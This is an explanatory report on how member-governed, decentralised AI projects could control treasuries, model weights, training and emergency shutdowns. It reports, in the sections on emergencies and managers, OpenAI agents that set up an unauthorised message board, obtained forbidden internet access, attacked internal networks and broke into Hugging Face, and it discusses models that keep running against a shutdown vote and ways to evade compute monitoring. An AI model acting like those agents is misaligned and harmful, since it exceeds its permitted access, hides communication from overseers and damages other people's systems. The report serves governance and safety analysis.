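A smart contract has more control over the treasury than over compute or model weights. Suppose the example project pays for its 20-million-dollar training run in ten equal instalments. If members vote to stop after the third, the contract keeps the remaining 14 million dollars without anyone's cooperation. But the chips keep running until the supplier switches them off, and another customer could pay to finish the run.

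The contract also relies on an oracle, a service that passes outside data to a blockchain, to determine when an instalment is due. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can prove where data came from but not that it is true. If the chip supplier falsely reports that a tenth of the training is complete, the contract will pay anyway.

Projects without much money depend on donors. Marin, an open research project, is training a model with 535 billion parameters. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang donated the compute. If such a donor withdrew, contributors could vote to continue, but they would have to find compute elsewhere.

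### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and the non-profit's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

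A law firm's later review found that the board had acted within its discretion in dismissing Altman, although his conduct had not required it. But the board could not run the company without its staff, who had job offers from a firm with plenty of chips. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about 86 billion dollars.

The crisis is weaker evidence about votes by members, because four directors had decided in private and explained little. A thousand people who had debated openly might have won over the staff, especially if the staff had votes too. But if the staff had still disagreed, the members would have been in the same position as the board. Even closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work, because Microsoft had rights to use its technology. An auditor should therefore ask who could rebuild the project elsewhere without the members'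 consent, and what those people would lack.

One response is to give staff formal power. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm that gave employees shares with ten times the usual votes when it went public in 2021. The paper also warns that employees may lack information and may not serve the public when a few of them stand to make a lot of money. The OpenAI letter is hard to interpret because the staff were defending both their organisation and their shares.

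### Legal forms and members' liability

Someone has to sign the contract for the chips and own the copyright in the code. If members haven't set up a legal entity, a court may decide that they have formed a partnership, which can make each partner liable for all its debts. American judges have let lawsuits proceed on this theory against members of bZx, a lending project that lost money to a thief, and against investment firms involved in governing Lido. Both were early rulings that did not settle who had to pay.

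Personal liability would change how members weigh releasing a model early. In the example project, a user with $1,000 of tokens could face part of a billion-dollar claim. This might make members more careful, but it might also deter cautious people from joining or voting. Limited liability avoids deterring them but removes the reason for more care. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer would have a reason to inspect the safety tests.

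| Legal form | How it can bind people to a vote | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Its constitution can require directors to carry out votes | Members may have no right to sue if directors refuse |
| Cooperative | Members own it and elect its board | It is hard to raise large sums from investors |
| Wyoming nonprofit association | Its rules can make members' votes binding, including votes through smart contracts | It cannot pay dividends, and foreign courts may not recognise it |
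| Purpose trust | A trust owns the company and must follow a written purpose | The purpose may not mention the question at issue |
| Golden share | An outside body can veto specified actions | The holder can stop things but cannot direct the work |

A Wyoming law that took effect in July 2024 lets DAOs organize as decentralized unincorporated nonprofit associations. An association needs at least 100 members and a common nonprofit purpose. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. It may earn money and pay people for their work, but it cannot distribute its profits. The example project has enough members, but its investors might prefer a form that allows dividends.

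Purpose trusts and golden shares can protect a mission from current members as well as from managers. A golden share could let an outside charity veto the sale of the weights. The Collective Intelligence Project considers a purpose trust stronger than an ordinary nonprofit parent, but notes that investors are wary of trusts and that a trust usually needs positive cash flow before it can borrow or take on investors. A cooperative may not remain one either, as with Visa, which began as a cooperative owned by banks and later passed to investors.

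All these forms make a vote legally enforceable against a director or contractor who refuses to follow it. A court can order someone to hand over a trademark or pay damages, but it can hardly make an engineer train a model well, and its order may come months after someone has taken a copy of the weights.

### Who holds the weights

In the simplest arrangement, one company hosts the weights and promises to follow the vote. Members can sue if it breaks that promise, but the company still has the weights.

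The project could instead encrypt the weights and split the key among seven people so that any five can restore it. The usual method hides the key in a curve. If only two people were needed, the curve would be a straight line, and the key would be the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Each person would hold one point on the line, so any two could work out the key, while one alone couldn't rule out any possible key. Requiring five people works the same way with a more complicated curve. If three of the seven lose their shares and there is no backup, nobody can decrypt the weights again. A smart contract can't simply hold the key instead, because blockchains don't keep data confidential by default.

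A split key controls who can start the model but is much less useful once the model is running, because the host has to decrypt the weights to use them and can then save a copy. To prevent this, key-holders could release the key only to a sealed chip running an approved program. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that people might still extract weights from secure hardware through side effects of its operation, and that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Training adds to the problem because it leaves copies on many chips and saves a series of earlier versions.

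Another approach is to divide the model so that nobody has all of it. A language model processes text in layers, so one machine can run the first few and pass its results to the next machine. An attacker could still leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every part. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the parts regularly so that those collected at different times don't work together.

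Suppose one machine finishes by multiplying its results by a matrix *V*, and the next starts by multiplying them by *U*. The protocol chooses a random invertible matrix *T* and makes the changes

$$V \to VT, \qquad U \to T^{-1}U$$

The two changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers as before. With single numbers instead of matrices, *V* = 6 and *U* = 5 multiply to 30. If *T* is 2, they become 12 and 2.5, which also multiply to 30. If the next *T* is 3, they become 36 and 5/6. A thief who combines the 12 from the first round with the 5/6 from the second gets 10 instead of 30. The machines discard each *T* after using it. In a real model, *T* would be a large matrix.

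Long and colleagues tested this on models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Ten thousand changes left the models' quality almost unchanged, and making one change every 30 seconds increased response time by 3%. Retraining mismatched parts to work together took at least 60% of the data needed to train from scratch. If the cost rose in proportion, stealing the example project's model this way would cost about 12 million dollars.

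The researchers work for Pluralis, which wants to share a model's income among those who supply the machines. If participants could copy the model, they could use it without paying, so there would be little income to share. The protection also assumes that no group controls more than a small part of the network. If the ten investors in the example project supplied most of the machines, they might hold every part at once and could copy the whole model.

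One party can hold all of a model's weights even when many machines share the training. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a system in which each machine trains one block of the model. In the main shared test, a coordinator assembled the blocks, and whoever runs such a coordinator has the complete weights.

### Publishing the weights and the right to leave

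Copies of published weights spread too quickly for members to recall them. Barnett estimates that the top open models are about a terabyte in size, which takes less than five hours to download at 500 megabits per second. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. Sharing the weights with a small group first is not much safer, because the group could pass copies on.

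Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, add that serving a published model to large numbers of people still requires specialised chips that most people can't afford. These chips are mostly in large data centres, where governments could intervene but the project's members could not unless they owned the data centres.

The freedom to copy a project can protect a minority, because a majority that expects people to leave has a reason to compromise with them. A fork is a copy that a separate group develops in its own way. After Justin Sun won control of Steem in 2020, opponents forked the blockchain to create Hive and left out the tokens he had acquired. He still controlled Steem, but he couldn't make its users and programmers stay.

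A fork is less useful to the minority in an AI project. If 100 users left the example project with a copy of the weights, they could keep using the current model, but they would have no treasury or chips to train the next one. A fork could also undermine a vote for safety, because if 90% of members decided to withdraw a model because it helped criminals, the other 10% could keep offering it.

Unextractable weights would prevent this kind of fork, but they would also prevent members from taking the model away from a corrupt majority. A reasonable compromise for a risky model is to let everyone copy the code and training records but not the weights. Dissatisfied members could then train a new model at their own expense.

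### Training on many owners' machines

A group could also avoid depending on one host by training the model on its members' own machines. Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as training in which many people supply the machines and there is no central coordinator, and distinguish it from distributed training, which runs across several data centres under one company's control. No system fully met their definition of decentralised training when they wrote in 2025.

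The main technical obstacle is slow internet connections. Chips in a data centre normally combine their results after every small training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home connections would take 5,000 years. Newer methods have machines exchange much less data, much less often. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the procedure for a model with 72 billion parameters:

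1. Each participant starts a round with a full copy of the current model and trains it for 30 steps on their own share of the data, which takes about 20 minutes.
2. Their software works out how the weights have changed and keeps only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits each. It saves the rest to add to the next round.
3. A validator, which checks contributions, selects up to 20 participants for the round.
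4. Everyone downloads the selected changes and averages them to get the same new model.

If θ stands for the shared weights, *R* for the number of selected participants and α for the size of the step, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_r$$

Here Δ is the compressed difference between the old weights and a participant's new ones (old minus new). If α is 1 and there is no compression, the new model is the average of the participants' models. Compression makes the messages more than 146 times smaller, so exchanging them takes about 70 seconds per round.

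Anyone could join the run without approval, but they needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. The validator selected an average of about 17 per round, largely by measuring how much their changes improved the model on sample data. Participants exchanged files through storage operated by one company, Cloudflare, and the run was coordinated on Bittensor, a blockchain network that Covenant has since left.

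People who supplied chips had little say in what the model would be like. The company Covenant AI chose the data and the training schedule. It also fine-tuned the model outside the network, and fine-tuning is the stage where votes on the model's behaviour would have mattered most.

The following table compares the largest runs with available figures. Compute is estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of word pieces in the training data.

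| Model | Organisation | Parameters | Word pieces | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Marin's model, on donated compute | Marin | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion planned | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

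The estimate for Marin is based only on its active parameters, the 23 billion it uses for each word piece. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a larger decentralised model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. The company doesn't state in its press release how much data it used, and it promises to publish the weights of a retrained version, so its claim is hard to compare with the others.

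Prime Intellect has also used more than 800 machines to improve an existing model, INTELLECT-2, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and learns from the best-scoring attempts. This method suits scattered machines because most of them only have to produce attempts. But the company used a central cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3.

### The gap to the leading laboratories

Covenant-72B, which appeared in March 2026, performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's model, but did worse on some common-sense tests. This is a good result for a model trained on about half as much data, but Meta had reached this level more than two and a half years earlier.

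Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Covenant-72B's compute was within the range of those earlier runs, so it didn't close the gap. Leading laboratories had been increasing their compute about fivefold each year. If that continued, the gap would have grown to a factor of several thousand by October 2026. Marin's run, if it finishes as planned, will use about five times as much compute as Covenant's, still far less than the leading models.

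Decentralised training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If they and centralised runs both kept growing at their current rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Whether they can catch up depends on how many machines people will contribute. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, points out that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times what the 350,000 chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw. This suggests that payment can attract enormous resources.

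Epoch AI instead compares the value of the equipment. It estimates that Bitcoin's machines and buildings are worth about 30 billion dollars, enough for only about one gigawatt-scale AI data centre. This comparison is better because mining machines can't train models, and an AI network would have to attract much more expensive chips. Spreading work across more machines also makes training less efficient. A rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 machines would need six times as much computation as a central cluster for the same result. Epoch AI thinks much larger runs are technically feasible but doubts that they will reach the frontier this decade.

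Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, is much more confident. It reports that in June Pluralis ran training for an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of different machines, including gaming computers, and claims that every major objection has been answered. The run may show that ordinary people can take part, but a model of that size is little evidence of whether this approach can compete with the leading laboratories.

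### Stopping a model that many people run

Spreading the machines among many owners prevents one company from overriding a vote by controlling the servers. It also makes the model harder for the members to shut down, because it keeps running as long as enough machines remain online, whereas a few people can switch off a data centre. Long calls this the "no-off" problem and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the approach.

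Suppose each of the example project's 1,000 members runs one machine, and the model is divided into 20 parts with 50 copies of each. The members vote nine to one to shut the model down, and the 900 who voted for the shutdown switch off their machines. Together, the remaining 100 machines still have about a nine-in-ten chance of holding at least one copy of every part. If every member had a full copy, as in Covenant's run, one machine could be enough to preserve the whole model.

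Money makes this harder because, if participants earn a share of the model's income, those who stay online could earn more when others leave, and newcomers would have a reason to join. Long suggests that opponents could sabotage a dangerous training run by joining it and repeatedly sending bad updates, but this works only if the network is poor at detecting false work. Better proofs of training would help members hold engineers to a vote, but would also remove this way of stopping a dangerous run.

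Governments may have trouble finding such a run. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could split training among several cloud companies so that each part falls below the size that must be reported. Investigators could look for regular bursts of data between the sites, but INTELLECT-1's machines worked for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and a developer could lengthen or vary the interval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if these training methods keep scaling, authorities could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he accepts that skilled developers might evade such monitoring.

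Supporters argue that decentralisation still reduces the overall danger. Long expects networks to publish their data and methods, require broad agreement before anyone changes the model, and give laboratories a reason to cooperate instead of racing. Kryś and colleagues also suggest that collectively owned models could limit the power of a few companies and let people contribute private data without handing it over, but take no position on whether decentralising AI is good overall.

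The transparency argument is the strongest of these, because outsiders could inspect a training recipe that companies would usually keep secret. The racing argument is much weaker while decentralised networks remain so far behind, because the leading laboratories have little reason to join. Long's proposal would also give people ownership in proportion to the compute they supply, so whoever had the most chips would have the most influence, much as large holders do under token voting.

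A project could have an off switch by keeping one essential part of the model only on machines run by several custodians whom the members appoint. Everyone else could supply computing power, but the model would stop if the custodians withdrew their part. The members would have to choose custodians willing to give up income when a vote required it, and a government or a thief would know whom to pressure.

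## Emergencies, confidential information and influence on voters

Custodians who hold an off switch need someone to tell them when to use it. If members must vote on that decision under rules like Compound's, the custodians receive the instruction about a week after a member submits the proposal.

### A one-week vote and a three-day intrusion

From Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials, but did not yet know which AI model was responsible.

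The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the tests, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the intrusion. OpenAI announced this the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

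Suppose members had been able to stop the tests by a vote. The table shows when their decision would have taken effect under a one-week cycle and under the 27-day minimum for ordinary decisions at Arbitrum, a DAO that runs blockchain networks.

| Start of the vote | One-week cycle | Arbitrum's cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage | 12 July | 1 August |
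| 11 July: the intrusion begins | 18 July | 7 August |
| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses it | 23 July | 12 August |
| 20 July: OpenAI traces it to its own agents | 27 July | 16 August |

Only a vote started on 5 July would have taken effect before the intrusion ended, and even that would have been a day late. Other DAOs can be slower than Compound. Uniswap's voting period alone is seven days, according to Tally's *OpenZeppelin Governor*.

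But discovering the cause would have taken longer than the vote. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to discover that its own agents were behind it. A committee that could act within an hour would have had nothing to act on for most of that time, unless someone had recognised the earlier warning signs.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

DAOs usually deal with emergencies by electing a small council that can act without waiting for a vote and answers to the members afterward. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, for example, Arbitrum's Security Council has 12 members, and nine of them can put any software change into effect immediately in a security emergency. The council must then publish a report explaining what it did and why. Nine members can also approve routine upgrades without a vote, but these go through waiting periods that give users time to withdraw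 their money.

Token holders elect six of the 12 members each year. A vote on Frisson's proposal, *Security Council Election Process Improvements*, lengthened terms from one year to two. In the final round, votes cast in the first week count fully, and the weight of later votes falls steadily to zero over the next two weeks. This makes a last-minute surprise like the one at Compound much harder. The constitution also advises against electing more than three people from one organisation, because four members can block a decision that needs nine signatures.

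Security Council members receive 5,000 dollars a month in Arbitrum's token, ARB. According to *Security Council Members*, they must be reachable in an emergency and take part in security drills.

The token holders can remove a council member early, but only if five sixths of the votes cast are in favour and enough tokens are voted. They can also abolish the council, which takes at least 42 days. The constitution forbids the council to use its emergency powers without a real emergency, but nine members' signatures would have the same technical effect whether or not there was one. Nine members who ignored the rule could apparently replace the voting program while the vote to abolish the council was still running.

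The council has used these powers at least three times:

| Emergency action | Time taken | What the council did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 7 days from notice | Fixed two flaws that could have halted the networks |
| April 2026 | Within 3 days of the theft | Froze about 71 million dollars of stolen coins |
| May 2026 | 66 hours from notice | Closed a flaw that could have blocked members' proposals |

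Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) shows that in the May case, members signed only 40 minutes after the fix was ready. Nearly all the response time went into reviewing the problem and preparing the change. These were software repairs. Switching something off should be faster, but only if someone has prepared the switch beforehand.

The April case was more controversial. Thieves had taken about 292 million dollars from another project, Kelp DAO, and moved part of it to Arbitrum. The Arbitrum Security Council briefly changed the network's software so that it could move the coins without the holder's consent. Its post, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dates this to 11:26 pm New York time on 21 April. It must have been the 20th, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared just after midnight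 on the 21st.

Most members who replied to the post approved, but several asked for published criteria for using such a power again, and one wrote that "governance shouldn't rely on luck".

The council left the release of the coins to the token holders, which took much longer than the freeze. In an advisory poll in May, about 91% of votes favoured release, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* lists a binding vote of at least 14 days among the remaining steps. Meanwhile, people with old court judgments against North Korea, whose hackers allegedly carried out the theft, had claimed the coins, and an American court had restricted their transfer. The court then allowed a vote on sending the coins to the company Aave LLC, where the restriction would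 still apply, according to the amended proposal, *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* (2026). An emergency measure can therefore last for weeks and pass partly out of the members' control.

Other councils have much narrower powers. ENS DAO's council has a mandate only to cancel malicious proposals, which takes four of its eight members. Like Compound's guardian, a compromised council could cancel a proposal to remove it, so ENS DAO set a two-year limit, after which anyone can switch off the council's power. In *Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, katherine.eth proposed a successor that would need five signatures and have a procedure for removing members who exceed their mandate.

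### Rules for an AI project's council

An AI project could combine the speed of Arbitrum's council with the narrow mandate of the ENS council. The example project might adopt these rules for a council of seven:

1. Any two members can pause a training run or a service for 48 hours, and any five can extend the pause to 14 days.
2. The council cannot start a run, release a model, publish or change weights, or spend money.
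3. The council's power over an incident ends after 14 days. A hosted service then resumes unless the members vote to keep it off. A risky training run stays off until they vote to restart it.
4. The council publishes a report within three days. The members then vote on what to do next and on whether to keep the council, and the council cannot cancel either vote.
5. A second pause for the same reason needs a vote.

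Two signatures may seem too few to stop a run that costs millions. The reason is that people sleep, travel and lose their phones. If each of *n* members can respond within an hour with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least *m* of them is

$$P = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With *p* at 70%, the chance of getting two signatures out of seven is 99.6%, compared with 65% for five out of seven and 49% for Arbitrum's nine out of twelve. A high threshold makes sense for the power to rewrite the software, but it would often delay a pause. With the low threshold, however, two careless or bribed members can stop work for two days.

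The 14-day limit has to be longer than the members' own procedure. A report after three days and a seven-day vote leave four days to spare. If the project used Arbitrum's 27-day procedure, the council's power would expire before the members had decided anything. Compound has considered a proposal for a faster track for routine settings, under which three of five named organisations would approve a change and members would have three days to veto it before a one-day timelock.

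The council also needs tools that work in an emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, safety filters that couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker blocked the requests. Its staff had to use an open model on their own machines instead. A project can hold a drill to find such problems and to check whether the chip supplier stops the run when the council asks.

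### Results that voters misread or cannot see

After a pause, members have to judge whether the council was right, and safety results are easy to misread. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, 93% came from those 198. OpenAI concluded that agents stuck on apparently impossible tasks tried increasingly risky methods, so the failures were a warning sign. A member who saw only the number of unsolved tasks might have taken it as a reassuring limit on the models' abilities.

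Members could ask for test results in a form that helps them decide whether to release the model. For example, a table of scores could include, for each test, the score at which the evaluators would advise against release. Members should also know whether the evaluators tested the model with its safeguards on, because a test without them measures what the model could do if someone removed them.

Some findings are too dangerous to publish right away. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) describes a case from September 2024, when the Arbitrum Foundation told the elected council about two flaws that could have let anyone halt Arbitrum's networks. Three days later, council members received the repaired code and an outside firm's audit. The public first got a software update without its source code or any mention of security, and the council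 published the details after the repair. Nobody had exploited the flaws.

Delayed disclosure works when secrecy is needed only until a repair is in place. If testers find that a published AI model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, the project can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, so the details may have to stay secret for years. The project can still publish the conclusion and a hash of the sealed evidence, but members would have to trust whoever had read the evidence.

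### Evaluators, random panels and delegates

Outside specialists are the obvious people to read such evidence, but even a good independent review can leave out what members most need to know if its scope is too narrow. After the July incident, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says that the unauthorised communication began in May and that agents were attacking its internal networks until 19 July. Members should therefore set the scope of such reviews, and evaluators should be free to list any records that the project withheld.

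Specialists can estimate how likely a harm is, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. A project could give that question to a panel of randomly chosen members who see the confidential evidence. American grand juries are a partial precedent. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members of the public, who hear evidence in secret and decide whether to charge a suspect. Prosecutors choose most of what they hear, and grand juries rarely refuse to bring charges. This precedent suggests that ordinary people can work with confidential material, but that whoever presents the evidence has a great deal of influence. The project's panel would therefore need its own adviser and the right to demand documents.

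A larger panel reflects the membership more accurately but is more likely to leak the evidence. A random panel of 25 can easily differ from the whole membership by 20 percentage points, compared with about seven for a panel of 200. But if each person has a 1% chance of leaking the evidence, the chance of a leak is 22% with 25 people and 87% with 200. For evidence about a weapon, the smaller panel is probably better.

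Members could also delegate by subject, giving their votes on safety to one person and on spending to another. Germany's Pirate Party used a website called LiquidFeedback that allowed this. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) found that a few members collected enough delegations to have great theoretical power, but often voted with the majority. This is mildly reassuring, but the party was voting on public business. If a delegate votes based on secret evidence, the members who chose them can't tell good judgement from carelessness until the evidence comes out.

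A project can combine the three approaches because they serve different purposes. Evaluators could establish what the model does, a panel could decide whether the risk is acceptable, and delegates could make the many smaller safety decisions that would take too long to bring to a panel.

### Software that votes for members

Members who have no time to read proposals could let software vote for them. In 2025 the NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, said it was developing AI delegates that would learn a member's preferences and vote accordingly. In early 2026 Vitalik Buterin suggested personal agents that would infer a person's views from their writing and conversations, and ask the person when unsure.

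In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea by simulating how an AI voter would have voted on more than 3,000 past DAO proposals. Its choices agreed closely with the real results. This is weak evidence of good judgement because most DAO proposals pass easily, so a program that always voted yes would also agree with most results. A better test would use contested proposals and have members judge afterwards whether the software had voted as they wished.

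Voting software could raise turnout, but it could also concentrate power unnoticed. Suppose 200 members of the example project cast their own votes under an equal vote, and another 300 have assistants built on one company's model vote for them. If the assistants tend to make the same choices, their 300 votes can outweigh the other 200, and the company could change those 300 votes with a single update. Proof of personhood would not reveal this concentration of power, just as it did not reveal Idena's pools.

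The conflict of interest is worse when the vote concerns the company that supplies the assistant, or the assistant's own model. A project could limit this by making members confirm votes on irreversible decisions themselves and by publishing how many votes came through each model. But members might approve whatever the assistant suggests, or lie about which model they used.

AI-run accounts can influence a vote without casting one. In forum discussions before a vote, members may take the number of supportive comments as a sign of what others think. If 30 people usually comment, 60 AI-run accounts could make an unpopular proposal look widely supported. The project can restrict its own forum to verified members, but it can't check every private message or outside website where they discuss the vote.

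### How persuasive AI is

The best recent evidence on persuasion is a preprint that first appeared in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The software assigned partners at random and did not tell people whether they were talking to an AI. A control group discussed a non-political topic with a chatbot.

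The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to international debating finalists and champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, were paid for time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
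| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching had no statistically clear effect on how persuasive they were.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them inaccurate information.

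In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a one-pound bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations.

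None of the experiments involved a governance vote. The participants were paid to talk to a stranger about public policy, whereas members of a project may own its tokens, know the people involved and hear from both sides. Many members would close the chat long before 14 minutes. A shift of 13 points on an attitude scale doesn't mean that 13% of voters change sides. In the result closest to a vote, 48% of people who initially opposed a position said in a survey that they supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

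The findings still give a project reasons for caution. A DAO vote lasts days, so an effect that fades over months could decide it. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that if both sides use the same few AI systems, the companies supplying them could sway the result by choosing which positions their models will generate arguments for. An AI company whose own model was on the ballot would have an obvious motive to do this.

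For a decision as final as publishing weights, the members could hold two votes several months apart and require both to pass. This would weaken the effect of a single round of persuasion, though the researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain that effect. Limiting the length and frequency of forum posts would also reduce the AI's advantage, but it would make complicated objections harder to explain.

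### What managers don't know either

Critics can use all this to argue that members are too slow, uninformed and easily persuaded to govern a powerful AI system. Defenders of broad voting can reply that managers have similar weaknesses. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed the faults they could see, and the tests resumed. Managers are also busy and read summaries, and nothing in the persuasion study suggests they would be immune to a well-informed chatbot.

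Late May was about six weeks before the intrusion, so even a one-week vote would have been fast enough if the team's observation had reached a council and then the members. The main problem for the members, as for the managers, would have been that they could act but didn't have the information.

Managers do have the advantage of speed once they know something is wrong. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests on the day of the alert. By 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported, they had also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. A membership of 1,000 could not have done this by voting on each step.

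Members don't have to vote on each step if they set limits in advance. They could decide in January that any test stops when an agent reaches the internet without permission, and the staff or an automatic monitor would carry out that decision in July. A spending cap works the same way. Such limits let the project respond quickly in an emergency even if members are unavailable or poorly informed, and a last-minute campaign is less able to influence the decision.

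Limits set in advance fail if nobody notices that an event falls under them. OpenAI had already prohibited the internet access that its agents obtained, but the breach did not stop the tests in May. The example project could require staff to report every breach to the council within a day, however minor it looks. Most reports would describe harmless faults, and the council would have to keep reading them carefully for months.

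## Checking who is in control: Bittensor and the ASI Alliance

A project's published rules may describe a vote that it has abolished or not yet introduced. To find out who is in control, an auditor should therefore check what each account can do and what happened when people disagreed.

### Eight questions for an auditor

| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can propose a change? | The program's list of accounts that may submit one | The founders chose everyone on the list |
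| Who can vote, and with what weight? | Balances and registrations at recent votes | A few accounts can decide alone |
| Who puts the result into effect? | The transactions that carried out recent decisions | Someone must sign after the vote and may refuse |
| Who can act without a vote? | Admin keys, multisigs and server accounts | The key-holders are anonymous or share an employer |
| Who can change the voters? | Rules for adding and removing voters and key-holders | People in office must approve their own removal |
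| Who pays the builders? | Treasury payments, new tokens, donors' contracts | One party can cut off a team's income |
| Who holds the model weights? | Hosting contracts, storage accounts, saved versions | One company has the only copy |
| When did the founders last lose a vote? | Rejected proposals and what followed | They never have, or they went ahead anyway |

The code running on the blockchain is the best evidence for the first five questions. Past transactions are the next best, because they show which accounts have used their powers. Documentation is less reliable because people forget to update it, and a founder's announcement shows only what the founder intends. For money and weights, the auditor also needs to read contracts and talk to staff.

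Founders often drop an unpopular plan before anyone votes on it. This shows that members have influence, but not necessarily control, because the founders could have gone ahead. A vote that the founders lost and then obeyed is much stronger evidence of control. A long run of approved proposals shows little, because the founders may have proposed only what members already wanted.

### How Bittensor pays for AI work

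Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its token, TAO, for AI work. Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana founded it in 2019. It consists of subnets, separate markets that each pay for one kind of work, such as answering text prompts or storing data. A subnet's owner defines the task, "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Other TAO holders can stake their tokens with a validator, which gives the validator's scores more weight and earns the holders part of the validator's income.

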